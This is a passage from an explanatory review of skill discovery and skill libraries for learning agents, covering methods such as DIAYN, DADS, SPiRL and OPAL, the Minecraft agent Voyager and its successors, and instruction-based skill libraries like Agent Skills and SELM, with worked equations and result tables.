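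The controller with DIAYN's skills did better on both tasks than three learners without skills: TRPO and soft actor-critic, which are standard algorithms, and VIME, which adds a reward for exploration. In a variant for the ant, the discriminator received only the position of the robot's centre of mass, which encouraged skills that took the ant to different parts of the floor. This improved the result further, but the researchers had to decide in advance that position mattered.

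None of these baselines had two levels, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of discovered skills from the benefit of making decisions less often. VALOR's test in Ant-Maze did include a two-level agent trained from scratch, and the discovered skills brought no advantage there.

With this approach, the controller's weights determine how the choice of skill depends on the situation. The weights are trained on the task reward, so a new task generally requires a new controller, even though the skills stay the same.

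### Why options trained together degenerate

One could instead train the skills and the controller together on the task reward. Option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced in 2017, does this and also learns when each option should stop. Klissarov and colleagues describe two common failures, in which either the options shrink until each lasts a single step or one option runs all the time. Bacon and colleagues argued that this happens because single actions are enough to solve any task, so the agent doesn't need longer options to earn the full reward.

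An option that performs slightly better early in training can come to dominate. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the controller avoids options that currently perform badly, so those options get no reward signal to help them improve. DIAYN prevents this by choosing skills at random, so that every skill gets practice. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) also attributes the problem to the rule that decides when an option ends, which tends to suppress weaker options before the agent has explored them properly.

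That rule depends on the advantage of continuing option o in a new state s′,

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′),

where Q is the expected future reward if the option continues and V is the expected future reward if the controller chooses afresh. Training makes stopping more likely wherever the advantage is negative. If the controller always picks the best option, V equals the highest Q, so the advantage can never be positive. Any option that falls slightly behind another then becomes more likely to stop.

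The usual remedy is to add a constant, the deliberation cost, to the advantage. Suppose continuing is worth 9.8 and switching 10. The advantage is −0.2, which favours stopping, but with a deliberation cost of 0.5 the sum is +0.3 and the option continues. Someone has to choose this constant for each environment, and Klissarov and colleagues regard a more general solution as an open problem.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found that option-critic's learned stopping rule contributes nothing. When they forced every option to stop after each step, adding options still improved performance by as much as before. They traced the improvement to poor exploration inside the options. An option often settles on the first action that looks good in a state and never updates its behaviour there. In a typical option, this had happened in three fifths of the states. Adding options reduced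 the chance that all of them failed in the same state, from 59 to 4 per cent, but did not make any single option better. Once Liu and Jing restored exploration, one option was enough to solve the task. Better performance with more options therefore doesn't show that an option-critic agent has learned a useful set of skills.

### Skills with predictable effects

A planner can compare skills only if it can predict what they will do. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, therefore made predictability part of the discovery objective. Their method, DADS, maximises the mutual information between the skill code z and the next state s′, given the current state s. One can write this quantity in two ways:

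I(S′; Z | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | S′, S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z).

The first version measures how much a step reveals about the code, which leads to a discriminator like DIAYN's. DADS uses the second. H(S′ | S) is high when the skills, taken together, lead to many different next states. H(S′ | S, Z) is low when the code makes the next state easy to predict. As an average over codes and steps, the objective is

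E[ln p(s′ | s, z) − ln p(s′ | s)].

Both probabilities depend on the environment's dynamics, which are unknown. DADS therefore trains a network q(s′ | s, z), called the **skill dynamics**, to predict the next state from the current state and the code. Using q in the first term gives a lower bound on the objective, as using the discriminator does in DIAYN.

For the second term, DADS draws L codes at random and averages the network's predictions over them. The pseudo-reward becomes

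r = ln q(s′ | s, z) − ln[(1/L) Σᵢ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)].

The average weights all skills equally, as if each were equally likely to have reached s, which is wrong once different skills visit different areas. The final reward is therefore an approximation and no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

Suppose the ant moves one square north on a floor divided into squares. The reward depends on how well the skill dynamics predicted this step, both for the current skill and for the sampled ones:

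| Probability under the current skill | Average probability under the sampled skills | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The first skill gets the highest reward because its effect is both predictable and unusual. The second has an unpredictable effect, and the third has the same effect as all the others.

During training, the program alternates between improving the predictions and improving the policy. The half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards with several gaits. The objective discourages the flips that DIAYN's half cheetah had learned, because the landing is hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over, and the humanoid learned stable ways of walking. DADS also works with continuous codes. With a code of two numbers, the direction of the ant's path changed smoothly as the code changed.

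### Planning with the skill dynamics

When a task arrives, the agent uses the skill dynamics to choose skills without further training:

1. The planner samples a number of plans, each a sequence of skill codes.
2. The skill dynamics predict the states that each plan would produce.
3. The task's reward function scores the predicted states.
4. The planner averages the plans, with more weight on those that scored higher, and samples new plans around the average.
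5. After a few such rounds, the robot runs the first skill for a fixed number of steps, and the planner starts again from the new state.

In step 4, the weight of a plan with score r is proportional to exp(cr), where c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and two plans that start with the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) score −2 and −4. Their weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the next round samples its first code around (0.88, 0.12).

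Sharma and colleagues tested the planner on an ant that had to reach goals in a square with sides of 30 metres. The planner kept the ant closer to the goal on average than a leading method that plans over individual actions, even when that method had trained on the test goal. For goals up to about 20 metres away, the planner did about as well with a sparse reward, given only at the goal, as with a distance-based reward. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to reach any given goal failed with the sparse reward.

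They then trained the same kind of higher-level controller on two sets of skills. The controller using DADS skills matched the planner after another 200,000 steps of experience per goal, but the one using DIAYN skills could not steer the ant to its goals, even though DIAYN's discriminator had also received only the ant's position. The same DIAYN code often led to very different paths, so the controller couldn't rely on it.

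Distance may explain why this result appears to conflict with the waypoint experiment. DIAYN's waypoints were less than 3 metres from the starting point, while Sharma and colleagues' goals could be 21 metres away, which gives errors more time to accumulate.

In this approach, the planner uses the skill dynamics to predict what each skill would do in a given state, then ranks those outcomes with the task's reward function. Because the agent stores no preference for any skill, the planner can pick a different one in the same state when the goal changes, without any change to the networks. However, it can rank skills only by what the skill dynamics predict, so a model that predicts only position does not help with a task that depends on the robot's posture.

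### Twenty hours on a real robot

The original DADS discarded its data after each update, and collecting new data each time would take too long on a physical robot. Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to reuse older data. Each time the policy trained on a stored step, the program recalculated that step's reward with the latest skill-dynamics model. In simulation, the adapted version needed as little as a quarter of the experience that the original did.

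D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, trained in a walled area of 4 by 4 metres. Training took 20 hours over three days and used about 300,000 steps of experience. An episode ended early if the robot tilted more than about 25 degrees, and D'Kitty learned to stay upright within the first hour. It developed a regular gait after five or six hours, and after about 16 hours it could move reliably in different directions.

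In 20 trials with randomly chosen skills, the robot covered an average of 2.17 metres in 10 seconds and fell 5 per cent of the time. When the planner chose the skills, the robot also walked to marked goals without extra training. Sharma and colleagues show examples of these walks but give no success rate.

The training needed no hand-written reward, but people had to put the robot back on its feet, tighten screws and sometimes replace motors. As the robot learned to travel further, it ran out of room, so the researchers cut the episodes from 200 steps to 60. The shorter episodes hurt learning, and the experiment stopped before the reward had levelled off.

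### Learning a skill prior from recordings

The more skills an agent has, the longer a new controller needs to try them out, yet most are pointless in any particular state. A robot holding a kettle by the handle has more reason to try lifting it than to try a sweeping movement. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) presents SPiRL, a method that learns which skills to favor in each state. It needs only recorded states and actions, without rewards or task labels. In one experiment, it learned from 400 sequences of people operating a robot arm in a simulated kitchen.

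SPiRL cuts the recordings into sequences of H actions and trains three networks on them:

- The encoder takes an action sequence a and gives a distribution q(z | a) over skill codes, each a list of ten numbers.
- The decoder turns a code back into H actions.
- The **skill prior** takes only the state s in which the sequence began and gives a distribution p(z | s) over codes.

The encoder and decoder form an ordinary variational autoencoder, with the action sequence as the data and the skill code as the latent variable. The prior over the codes is a standard normal distribution in every dimension.

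The skill prior minimises

E[KL(q(z | a) ‖ p(z | s))].

This divergence is large when the prior assigns low probability to a code that the encoder found in the recordings. If people sometimes lifted the kettle and sometimes tilted it, a prior that covered only lifting would have a high error on the recordings of tilting. Training therefore spreads the prior over all the skills in the data for similar states. This step does not change the encoder, so only the prior adapts.

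SPiRL's decoder does not receive the state. Each skill is therefore a short series of actions that runs without feedback, and the state affects only which skill the agent picks. VIC's grid experiments showed how much an agent can lose by committing to its moves in advance. SPiRL limits that loss by choosing a new skill every H steps. Pertsch and colleagues also tried giving the state to the decoder, but this made learning the later task less stable.

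### The penalty for departing from the prior

For a new task, SPiRL trains a higher-level controller π(z | s) to maximise

E[Σ (r̃(s, z) − α KL(π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)))],

where r̃ is the reward collected during the H steps of a skill and α sets the strength of the penalty. Soft actor-critic's bonus for random action has the same form, apart from a constant, if p is uniform. SPiRL replaces the uniform distribution with one that depends on the state.

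Suppose a robot is holding a kettle and has only three skills. The prior gives lifting a probability of 0.80, sweeping 0.15 and pushing 0.05. The new task happens to reward sweeping with 1 point and the other skills with nothing. With α at 0.5, the controller's options for this one decision look like this:

| Controller's probabilities for lift, sweep and push | Expected reward | Divergence from the prior | Penalty | Net value |
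|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 (same as the prior) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.41, 0.57, 0.03 (the best mixture) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The best mixture multiplies each prior probability by exp(reward ÷ α) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The robot now sweeps more often than it lifts, but it still lifts 41 per cent of the time even though lifting earns no reward. If α falls to 0.1, it sweeps almost every time. The prior therefore has most influence early in training, before the controller has learned which skills earn reward.

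SPiRL adjusts α automatically, raising it when the divergence is above a chosen target and lowering it when it is below. The target was 1 in a maze and 5 in the two robot tasks. If the controller keeps the prior's spread, these targets let it move its average code by about 1.4 and 3.2 standard deviations respectively.

### What the prior contributes

Pertsch and colleagues tested SPiRL on new tasks that resembled the recordings but were longer or arranged differently. They ran each method with three random seeds.

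The maze recordings came from small layouts, but the test layout was four times larger and had a reward only near the goal. SPiRL was the only method that reached the goal. Sampling skills from the prior took the agent through doorways and along corridors even before it had learned anything about the task, while sampling them uniformly often drove it into walls.

In a block-stacking task, SPiRL stacked 3.5 blocks on average, compared with 1.5 for the best alternative. In the kitchen, the robot had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light. The data did not include this sequence. In the runs that Pertsch and colleagues illustrate, the SPiRL agent completed all four steps. An agent with a prior over single actions completed two steps, and an agent with the same skills as SPiRL but no skill prior completed one step.

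The penalty for departing from the prior needs to stay in place while the controller learns. When Pertsch and colleagues only started the controller as a copy of the prior and then trained it with ordinary soft actor-critic, the bonus for random choices soon pulled it away from the prior, and learning slowed down.

The quality of the recordings also mattered. SPiRL stacked 2.0 blocks when half the data was replaced by random actions, and 1.0 when three quarters was. In the maze, SPiRL still learned to reach a distant goal every time from recordings of a clumsy agent that hit the walls 2.5 times per run.

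The choice of skill depends on the situation through both the skill prior and the controller. The prior is learned before the task begins and stores what earlier agents tended to do in similar states. The controller learns from the current task. In the maze, one prior helped separate controllers learn to reach three different goals, so it is not tied to a single goal. Whether such a prior amounts to a motive is a separate question.

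### PARROT and OPAL

*Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds the influence of the situation in one level lower, in the function that produces actions. It trains this function, a = f(z; s), to turn random numbers z into an action suited to the current camera image s. With a cup in view, most random inputs might produce movements towards the cup. A controller then learns which z to choose for a new task, with no penalty for unusual choices. Because the function is invertible, every possible action has a corresponding z, so the controller can in principle still take any action.

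The training data were 50,000 successful attempts to grasp or move objects, although about 10,000 were enough for good performance. On most of the new tasks, PARROT learned much faster than the alternatives, and soft actor-critic without the data made no progress on any of them. But a function trained only on grasping was almost useless for picking things up and putting them down. This is probably because the recordings never showed the gripper opening, so the agent hardly ever tried to open it, even though it could in principle.

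PARROT selects a new z at every step, whereas *OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) holds each code for ten steps. OPAL's decoder is a policy that receives the current state at every step, so the skill can react while it runs. Another network, like SPiRL's skill prior, predicts the code from the first state of a sequence. In the main experiments, this network is used to shape the codes during training, and a separate controller chooses among the skills.

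That controller learns entirely from recordings with rewards added, without new practice. Ajay and colleagues compared it with CQL, the same learning algorithm applied to single actions. The table gives success rates averaged over four seeds:

| Task | CQL | CQL with OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in a medium maze | 53.7% | 81.1% |
| Ant in a large maze | 14.9% | 70.3% |
| Kitchen, undirected recordings | 52.4% | 69.3% |
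| Kitchen, partly task-directed recordings | 50.1% | 80.2% |

When each skill lasted only one step, the advantage over CQL disappeared. Much of the gain therefore came from making decisions less often.

Later methods combine these ideas. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes two of them, ASPiRe and SkiMo. ASPiRe learns several skill priors from different datasets and weights them. SkiMo plans with a model of what each skill does, much as DADS does.

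### Finding skills with a grammar

SPiRL cuts recordings into pieces of equal length, so a cut can fall in the middle of a movement. It also needs recorded actions, which ordinary video lacks. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) finds the boundaries between skills from images alone. Its method, HiSD, assigns each frame to one of at most K skills according to its appearance, and penalises assigning nearby frames to different skills so that the assignment doesn't switch back and forth rapidly.

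HiSD then reduces each run of identical labels to one symbol and looks for repeated patterns. Suppose two episodes of a survival game look like this:

```
wood  table  pickaxe  stone
wood  table  stone
```

The pair "wood, table" occurs twice, so an algorithm called Sequitur replaces it with a new symbol, A. The episodes become "A, pickaxe, stone" and "A, stone". Pairs that include A can form larger units, and the algorithm removes any unit used only once. This produces a grammar in which larger skills consist of smaller ones.

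Harvey and colleagues compared HiSD with two earlier methods, OMPN and CompILE, which also received the recorded actions and the correct order of the subtasks. The score measures how much the discovered segments overlap with labels derived from game events, and a perfect match scores 100 per cent. Craftax is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft.

| Recordings | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE |
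|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, collecting wood and stone | 63% | 75% | 76% |
| Craftax, making a stone pickaxe in a fixed order | 66% | 30% | 45% |
| Minecraft, 14 kinds of skill | 38% | 14% | 6% |
| Minecraft, 44 kinds of skill | 31% | 14% | 6% |

HiSD did worse on the simplest task and better on the harder ones. In Minecraft, however, its grammar failed to find shared structure and produced a different structure for each of the 500 episodes. The same algorithm, Sequitur, found 293 structures when applied to the reference labels with 44 skills. Sequitur treats sequences as different even if they differ by one wrong label, so small segmentation errors prevent it from recognising repeated patterns.

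The agent needs recorded actions to use the skills. Harvey and colleagues train a policy to imitate each segment. They also train classifiers to predict from the state where the skill can start and when it should stop. A higher-level controller then learns from the task reward to choose among the skills that can start in the current state. In Craftax, it learned to make a wooden pickaxe almost perfectly within about 30,000 steps, while a learner restricted to single actions failed. In Minecraft, it collected a log half the time, whereas agents with skills built from the reference labels always succeeded.

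The classifiers supply the initiation set that most discovered skills lack, but the controller still picks the skill. With the grammar, the next skill also depends on what the agent has just done. Once the agent starts a composite skill such as A, it builds the table after collecting the wood because the recordings had that order, and the controller doesn't choose again between the two steps.

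## How Voyager builds a library of programs

Unlike HiSD, which extracts its skills from recordings, Voyager starts with no skills and writes its own as short JavaScript programs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the agent around OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and had it play Minecraft. The game has no fixed goal. Players gather materials to make tools, which give them access to better materials: a wooden pickaxe breaks stone, a stone pickaxe mines iron, and an iron pickaxe mines diamonds. Players call this progression the technology tree.

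Voyager uses separate GPT-4 prompts to propose the next task, write a program to carry it out, and judge whether the program succeeded.

### Proposing a task

The first prompt contains the ultimate goal, "to discover as many diverse things as possible", and instructions to propose a task that is novel and interesting but not too hard. It also lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. Some details are added only later so that the agent begins with basic skills. For example, nearby creatures are included after five completed tasks, and health and hunger after 15. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by asking and answering questions about the game.

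Voyager receives text but no images, so the prompt rules out tasks that must be checked by eye, such as placing torches. It also forbids building a shelter, even at night, because the agent is supposed to keep exploring.

### Writing and revising a program

Suppose GPT-4 proposes crafting a wooden pickaxe, and the agent already has a crafting table. Voyager uses the second prompt to get GPT-4 to write a JavaScript function that crafts the pickaxe. GPT-4 can use ready-made functions such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`, which Wang and colleagues wrote on top of Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters.

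A wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. If the first program mines only one log, the agent gets four planks from it, and turning two into sticks leaves only two. The crafting function then returns a message that the agent needs one more plank. Voyager puts this message into the next prompt with the failed code, and GPT-4 revises the program. Error messages from the JavaScript interpreter help in the same way. In one example, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and after the error it changed the program to craft a wooden axe.

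The agent keeps its planks and sticks between rounds. Suppose the second program mines another log and turns it into four more planks but doesn't craft the pickaxe. It runs without an error, and the agent ends up with six planks, four sticks and the crafting table. The third prompt contains the task and the agent's final state, and GPT-4 responds with a verdict and advice. In this case, which is one of the prompt's worked examples, the verdict is failure because the agent has the materials but no pickaxe, and the advice is to craft one from three planks and two sticks. The third program adds that step and passes.

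Voyager allows four rounds of this. If the fourth fails, it records the task as failed and requests a new one, though it may retry the failed task later.

The critic, as Wang and colleagues call the judging model, receives the result of a run but not the program. A faulty program can therefore pass if the run doesn't reach the fault. One stored program, `craftWoodenPlanks`, looks for a log in the inventory and calls another program to mine one if there is none. But it never checks the inventory again, so it can't determine which kind of plank to make from the new log, and the crafting step fails unless the agent already had a log. The critic can also reject a success. For example, it sometimes failed to recognise string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

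### Storage and retrieval

Once a program has passed, GPT-3.5 describes it in at most six sentences. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Voyager stores the program under that embedding.

When Voyager gets a new task, such as mining cobblestone, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it. Voyager combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, computes an embedding of the result, and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In a test with 309 samples, the closest match was correct 80.2 per cent of the time, and the top five included the correct program 96.5 per cent of the time. Voyager repeats the search in every round, so a new error message can change which programs it retrieves.

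Retrieval doesn't run any of these programs. It copies their code into the prompt, and GPT-4 can then call them, adapt them or ignore them. One of the programs in the *Voyager* paper works like this:

```
mineCobblestone:
    if there is no wooden pickaxe in the inventory:
        craftWoodenPickaxe
    hold the pickaxe
    explore until there is stone within 32 blocks
    mine 8 blocks of stone
```

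The third line calls an older program, so GPT-4 doesn't have to work out the planks and sticks again. Eight blocks of cobblestone are enough for a furnace. Another stored program, `smeltFiveRawIron`, calls `craftFurnace` if the agent doesn't have a furnace. It then finds a free spot, places the furnace and smelts the iron the agent needs for an iron pickaxe.

Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write general programs that check for the items they need. `smeltFiveRawIron` doesn't fully follow this instruction, since it always smelts five pieces and never checks for coal.

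### Results in 2023

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of using a language model as an agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT divides a large goal into smaller ones. They ran each method three times, with 160 rounds per run.

Voyager found between 58 and 67 different items per run. AutoGPT found between 11 and 25, and the other two never found more than five. The 2023 paper reports that Voyager found 3.3 times as many items as the best alternative, while the abstract of the journal version of *Voyager* (2024) gives 3.1. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents, which often stayed in one area.

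The next table shows how many rounds the agents needed, on average, to make their first tool from each material. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

The paper's best-known figure, that Voyager was up to 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, comes from the wooden tools (92 ÷ 6). The library contributed little to that speedup, because Voyager was already 13 times faster without it. It helped later, with iron tools and perhaps with diamond ones, though a single successful run is weak evidence for diamond.

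To test whether the programs would work elsewhere, the researchers moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks. GPT-4 divided each task into steps. The agents had three attempts at each task and at most 50 rounds per attempt. The table gives the average number of rounds in successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
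|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Bucket of lava | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | never |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

AutoGPT without the library failed every time, as did ReAct and Reflexion. With the library, AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts, so the library helped an agent that had not written it. But Voyager succeeded in 11 attempts without the library. The library mainly saved time, and the rest of Voyager's design mattered more for whether the agent succeeded.

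### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced individual parts and counted the items found:

- **Task proposer.** Choosing the next item at random from a list of 101 reduced the number of items by 93 per cent, which would leave about four. A fixed list of ten steps towards a diamond also did worse than the proposer.
- **Critic.** Without it, the agent found 73 per cent fewer items.
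- **GPT-4 as programmer.** With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.
- **Skill library.** Without it, the agent made normal progress at first but tended to level off later.
- **Feedback.** Performance also fell when the researchers left out either the game's messages or the interpreter's errors.

The random list often included items far beyond the agent's current tools, so the 93 per cent drop mostly shows that tasks need to come in a sensible order. No test removed only the instruction to seek novelty, so its own contribution is unknown. The critic also helped partly by saving time. Without a critic to end a task early, the agent spent all four rounds on every task and could attempt only 40 in a run.

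### Voyager's advantages

Voyager had several advantages over the other three agents. Only Voyager had a task proposer and a skill library. The others were told only to explore and collect as many items as possible. ReAct and AutoGPT also had no critic, and ReAct received no error messages. All three came from work on text tasks, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft.

The programming interface gave all four agents an advantage over programs that play from the screen. A single call to `mineBlock` finds a block within 32 blocks, walks to it, digs it out and picks it up. A program that plays with a mouse and keyboard has to learn each of these steps from images. The simulator also made the task easier, because a character that died came back nearby with its inventory intact. Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen because they considered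 the comparison unfair.

GPT-4 had also learned a lot about Minecraft in training. *Lomekwi* (2026) gives the example of rotten flesh, which zombies drop. An agent that has to discover how to get it must first meet a zombie and then recognise the connection. GPT-4 could have learned the connection from its training data, and the critic's prompt even includes an example that relies on it. Voyager's "discoveries" are therefore often items it hadn't collected before but that GPT-4 had already learned about. GPT-4 still made mistakes. It sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel.

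### Where the learning and the goal are located

As Voyager runs, its library and its lists of completed and failed tasks change, while GPT-4's weights stay the same. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) counts such a library as part of the agent's state and the rule for changing it as a learning rule. In that sense Voyager learns, and it stores what it learns as readable text outside the network.

A stored program runs only when another program calls it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill for a language-model agent by four components: a condition for when it applies, a policy, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which other code can call it. The first three correspond to the parts of an option. The definition allows the surrounding software to supply the first condition, and Voyager mostly works this way. Similarity search retrieves a program, and GPT-4 decides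 whether to call it. The checks inside the program, such as the one for a pickaxe, affect only what happens after the call.

The task proposer's prompt instructs it to seek novelty. Wang and colleagues describe the proposer as a form of novelty search that works through the prompt, and cite DIAYN as related work. In DIAYN, the pressure towards variety shapes the network's weights, whereas in Voyager it is a sentence that anyone can edit. Wang and colleagues left that sentence out of the new-world test, where the agent used the same library for four assigned tasks. GPT-4's training also affects which tasks it proposes.

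The task proposer receives the lists of completed and failed tasks, but not the stored programs. Its prompt discourages repeating a task unless the agent needs more materials, so success at fishing makes another fishing task less likely, other things being equal. In shard theory, success has the opposite effect, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

### Later Minecraft agents

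In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) ran Voyager's code with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Voyager made a diamond tool in two of six runs, the same proportion as in 2023. Their agent, PSN, made one in all six runs, taking 35 rounds on average, compared with 99 in Voyager's two successful runs. PSN records what each program requires and achieves, and plans backwards from the goal. When a task fails, it traces the calls to find the program responsible and repairs it. Without these repairs, PSN made no diamond tool in three runs.

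Shi and colleagues also counted how often stored programs call one another. When both agents used Qwen3-Coder-Next, a weaker model, PSN developed a few programs that many others called, but almost none of Voyager's programs were called by another. The chain from pickaxe to cobblestone may therefore be a best case. Voyager's programs may have helped mostly as examples for GPT-4 to copy from.

Other agents relied more on people to write the skills. ADAM has 47 hand-written skills and learns what each one requires and produces. With GPT-5-mini, it made a diamond tool in all three runs, after 74 rounds on average. ODYSSEY has 183 hand-written skills, and its language model only has to choose among them. *VoyagerVision* (2025) instead added images to Voyager's text. Wang and colleagues had already shown that Voyager could build a house and a portal when people described what was wrong with its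 attempts.

*Orak* (2025), a video game benchmark, provides separate evidence that storing code helps. GPT-4o scored 71 on Minecraft crafting tasks with an agent that saved and retrieved working code, and 50 with one that only reflected on its failures and planned. Three newer models each scored 75 with the code-saving agent and crafted a diamond pickaxe.

Agents without a programming interface have also obtained diamonds. Dreamer learned by reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for intermediate steps, and found its first diamond after about nine days of continuous play, according to Scientific American. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that getting a diamond took more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, all chosen based on the images on the screen.

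In October 2026, four AI agents finished Minecraft, as Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. The agents' only instruction was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They used the standard Mineflayer library, without the extra functions that Wang and colleagues had written for Voyager. They divided the work, communicated through the game's chat and a shared memory, and wrote 2,783 programs. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives an estimated cost of $520.

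The game was set to Easy, and the agents died 605 times. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and reached the dragon's world after 13.5 hours. Destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon took them another 13 hours.

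## How skill libraries grow, help and fail

Voyager's library held programs for a single game. Many of the libraries that followed in 2025 and 2026 hold written instructions for ordinary computer work, such as editing spreadsheets or analysing river data, and people share them online. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million such skills, without removing duplicates between sources. Skills people choose for a task usually help an agent. Skills agents write for themselves help in some experiments and hurt in others, and adding more skills can make an agent perform worse.

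### Loading instructions on demand

Anthropic introduced the **Agent Skills** format in October 2025. A skill in this format is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference documents. The file starts with a name and a short description, and the instructions follow. A skill for estimating flood risk might look like this:

```
name: flood-frequency
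description: Use this to estimate how often a river
             will flood from records of its flow.

1. Find the highest flow in each year.
2. Fit a Log-Pearson Type III distribution.
3. Calculate the flow expected once in 100 years.
```

The agent works inside a **harness**, the software that connects a language model to files and tools. At first, the harness gives the model only each skill's name and description. If the model judges that a skill fits the task, it opens the file, and the full instructions enter the prompt. This saves space in the prompt. The median SKILL.md file is about 1,200 tokens long, so 200 of them would take up about 240,000 tokens, while 200 descriptions of 50 tokens each would take up 10,000.

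The description plays a similar role to an option's initiation set, but it is only advice, and the model can misjudge it. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill. In the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 opened the skill on 97 per cent of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only 32 per cent, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 65 per cent in the Codex harness. Even on tasks where a model opened the skill, the best score for following the prescribed steps was 64 per cent.

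Two other systems, Agent Workflow Memory and SkillWeaver, build their skills from web tasks. *SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Workflow Memory as deriving reusable workflows while the agent works. SkillWeaver stores functions instead. The model has to read a workflow and carry out the steps itself, so it can adapt them if a website has changed. A function runs as code once the model calls it, which saves effort but makes the skill more likely to break when a page changes. The Agent Skills format allows both, because a skill folder can contain instructions and scripts. The format doesn't determine who writes a skill or whether anyone tests it.

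### Adding, scoring and deleting

A library that only grows will accumulate mistakes and near-copies. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a system that adds, edits, scores and deletes skills while the weights of the model that uses them stay fixed. Each skill has a utility score, which reflects the results of past tasks, and a confidence score, which rises or falls by one when the updating model votes for or against it. Each round has six steps:

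1. SELM finds skills in the task's category, or in a general category, and puts the best three into the prompt.
2. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks and receives a reward for each.
3. SELM updates the utility of the skills it used.
4. A language model studies the attempts whose rewards differed most from what the skills' utility suggested. It works through one category at a time, so that lessons from unrelated tasks don't mix.
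5. The model proposes up to five new skills and three edits, along with votes and deletions.
6. SELM runs the revised library on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if the score improves.

To rank skills in step 1, SELM calculates

R = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × utility.

A skill with a relevance of 0.9 and a utility of 0.2 scores 0.48, while a skill with a relevance of 0.6 and a utility of 0.8 scores 0.72. SELM therefore ranks the second skill higher, even though its text matches the task less closely.

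The update in step 3 is

u ← 0.6u + 0.4r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward on the tasks for which SELM retrieved the skill. If u is 0.5 and the average reward is 0.8, the new utility is 0.62. This doesn't measure what the skill contributed. A useless skill that SELM retrieves only for easy tasks will still get a high score, and three skills in the same prompt all get credit for the same success.

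SELM retires a skill if its utility falls below a threshold or its confidence falls below zero. Retired skills go to a "graveyard", and no new skill may use their names. The library holds at most 30 active skills. In less frequent updates, SELM searches for patterns that persist over a whole pass through the training tasks, and it can add "meta skills" that summarise them.

In one run, the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B started with five spreadsheet skills and scored 17.5 per cent on the separate set of tasks. Adding five more skills left the score unchanged. In the next pass, SELM added only two skills and voted against four, and the score rose to 30 per cent. With the final library of 11 skills, the model scored 36.4 per cent on the test tasks, compared with 30 per cent without skills.

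The gains were larger with Claude Opus 4.6. Without a harness, it fully solved 31.5 per cent of SkillsBench tasks with no skills, 36.3 per cent with an expert's document and 50.7 per cent with SELM. SELM was the best method in most comparisons. These scores aren't directly comparable with other SkillsBench results, because the benchmark's tasks have changed between releases (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

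### Merging and refining

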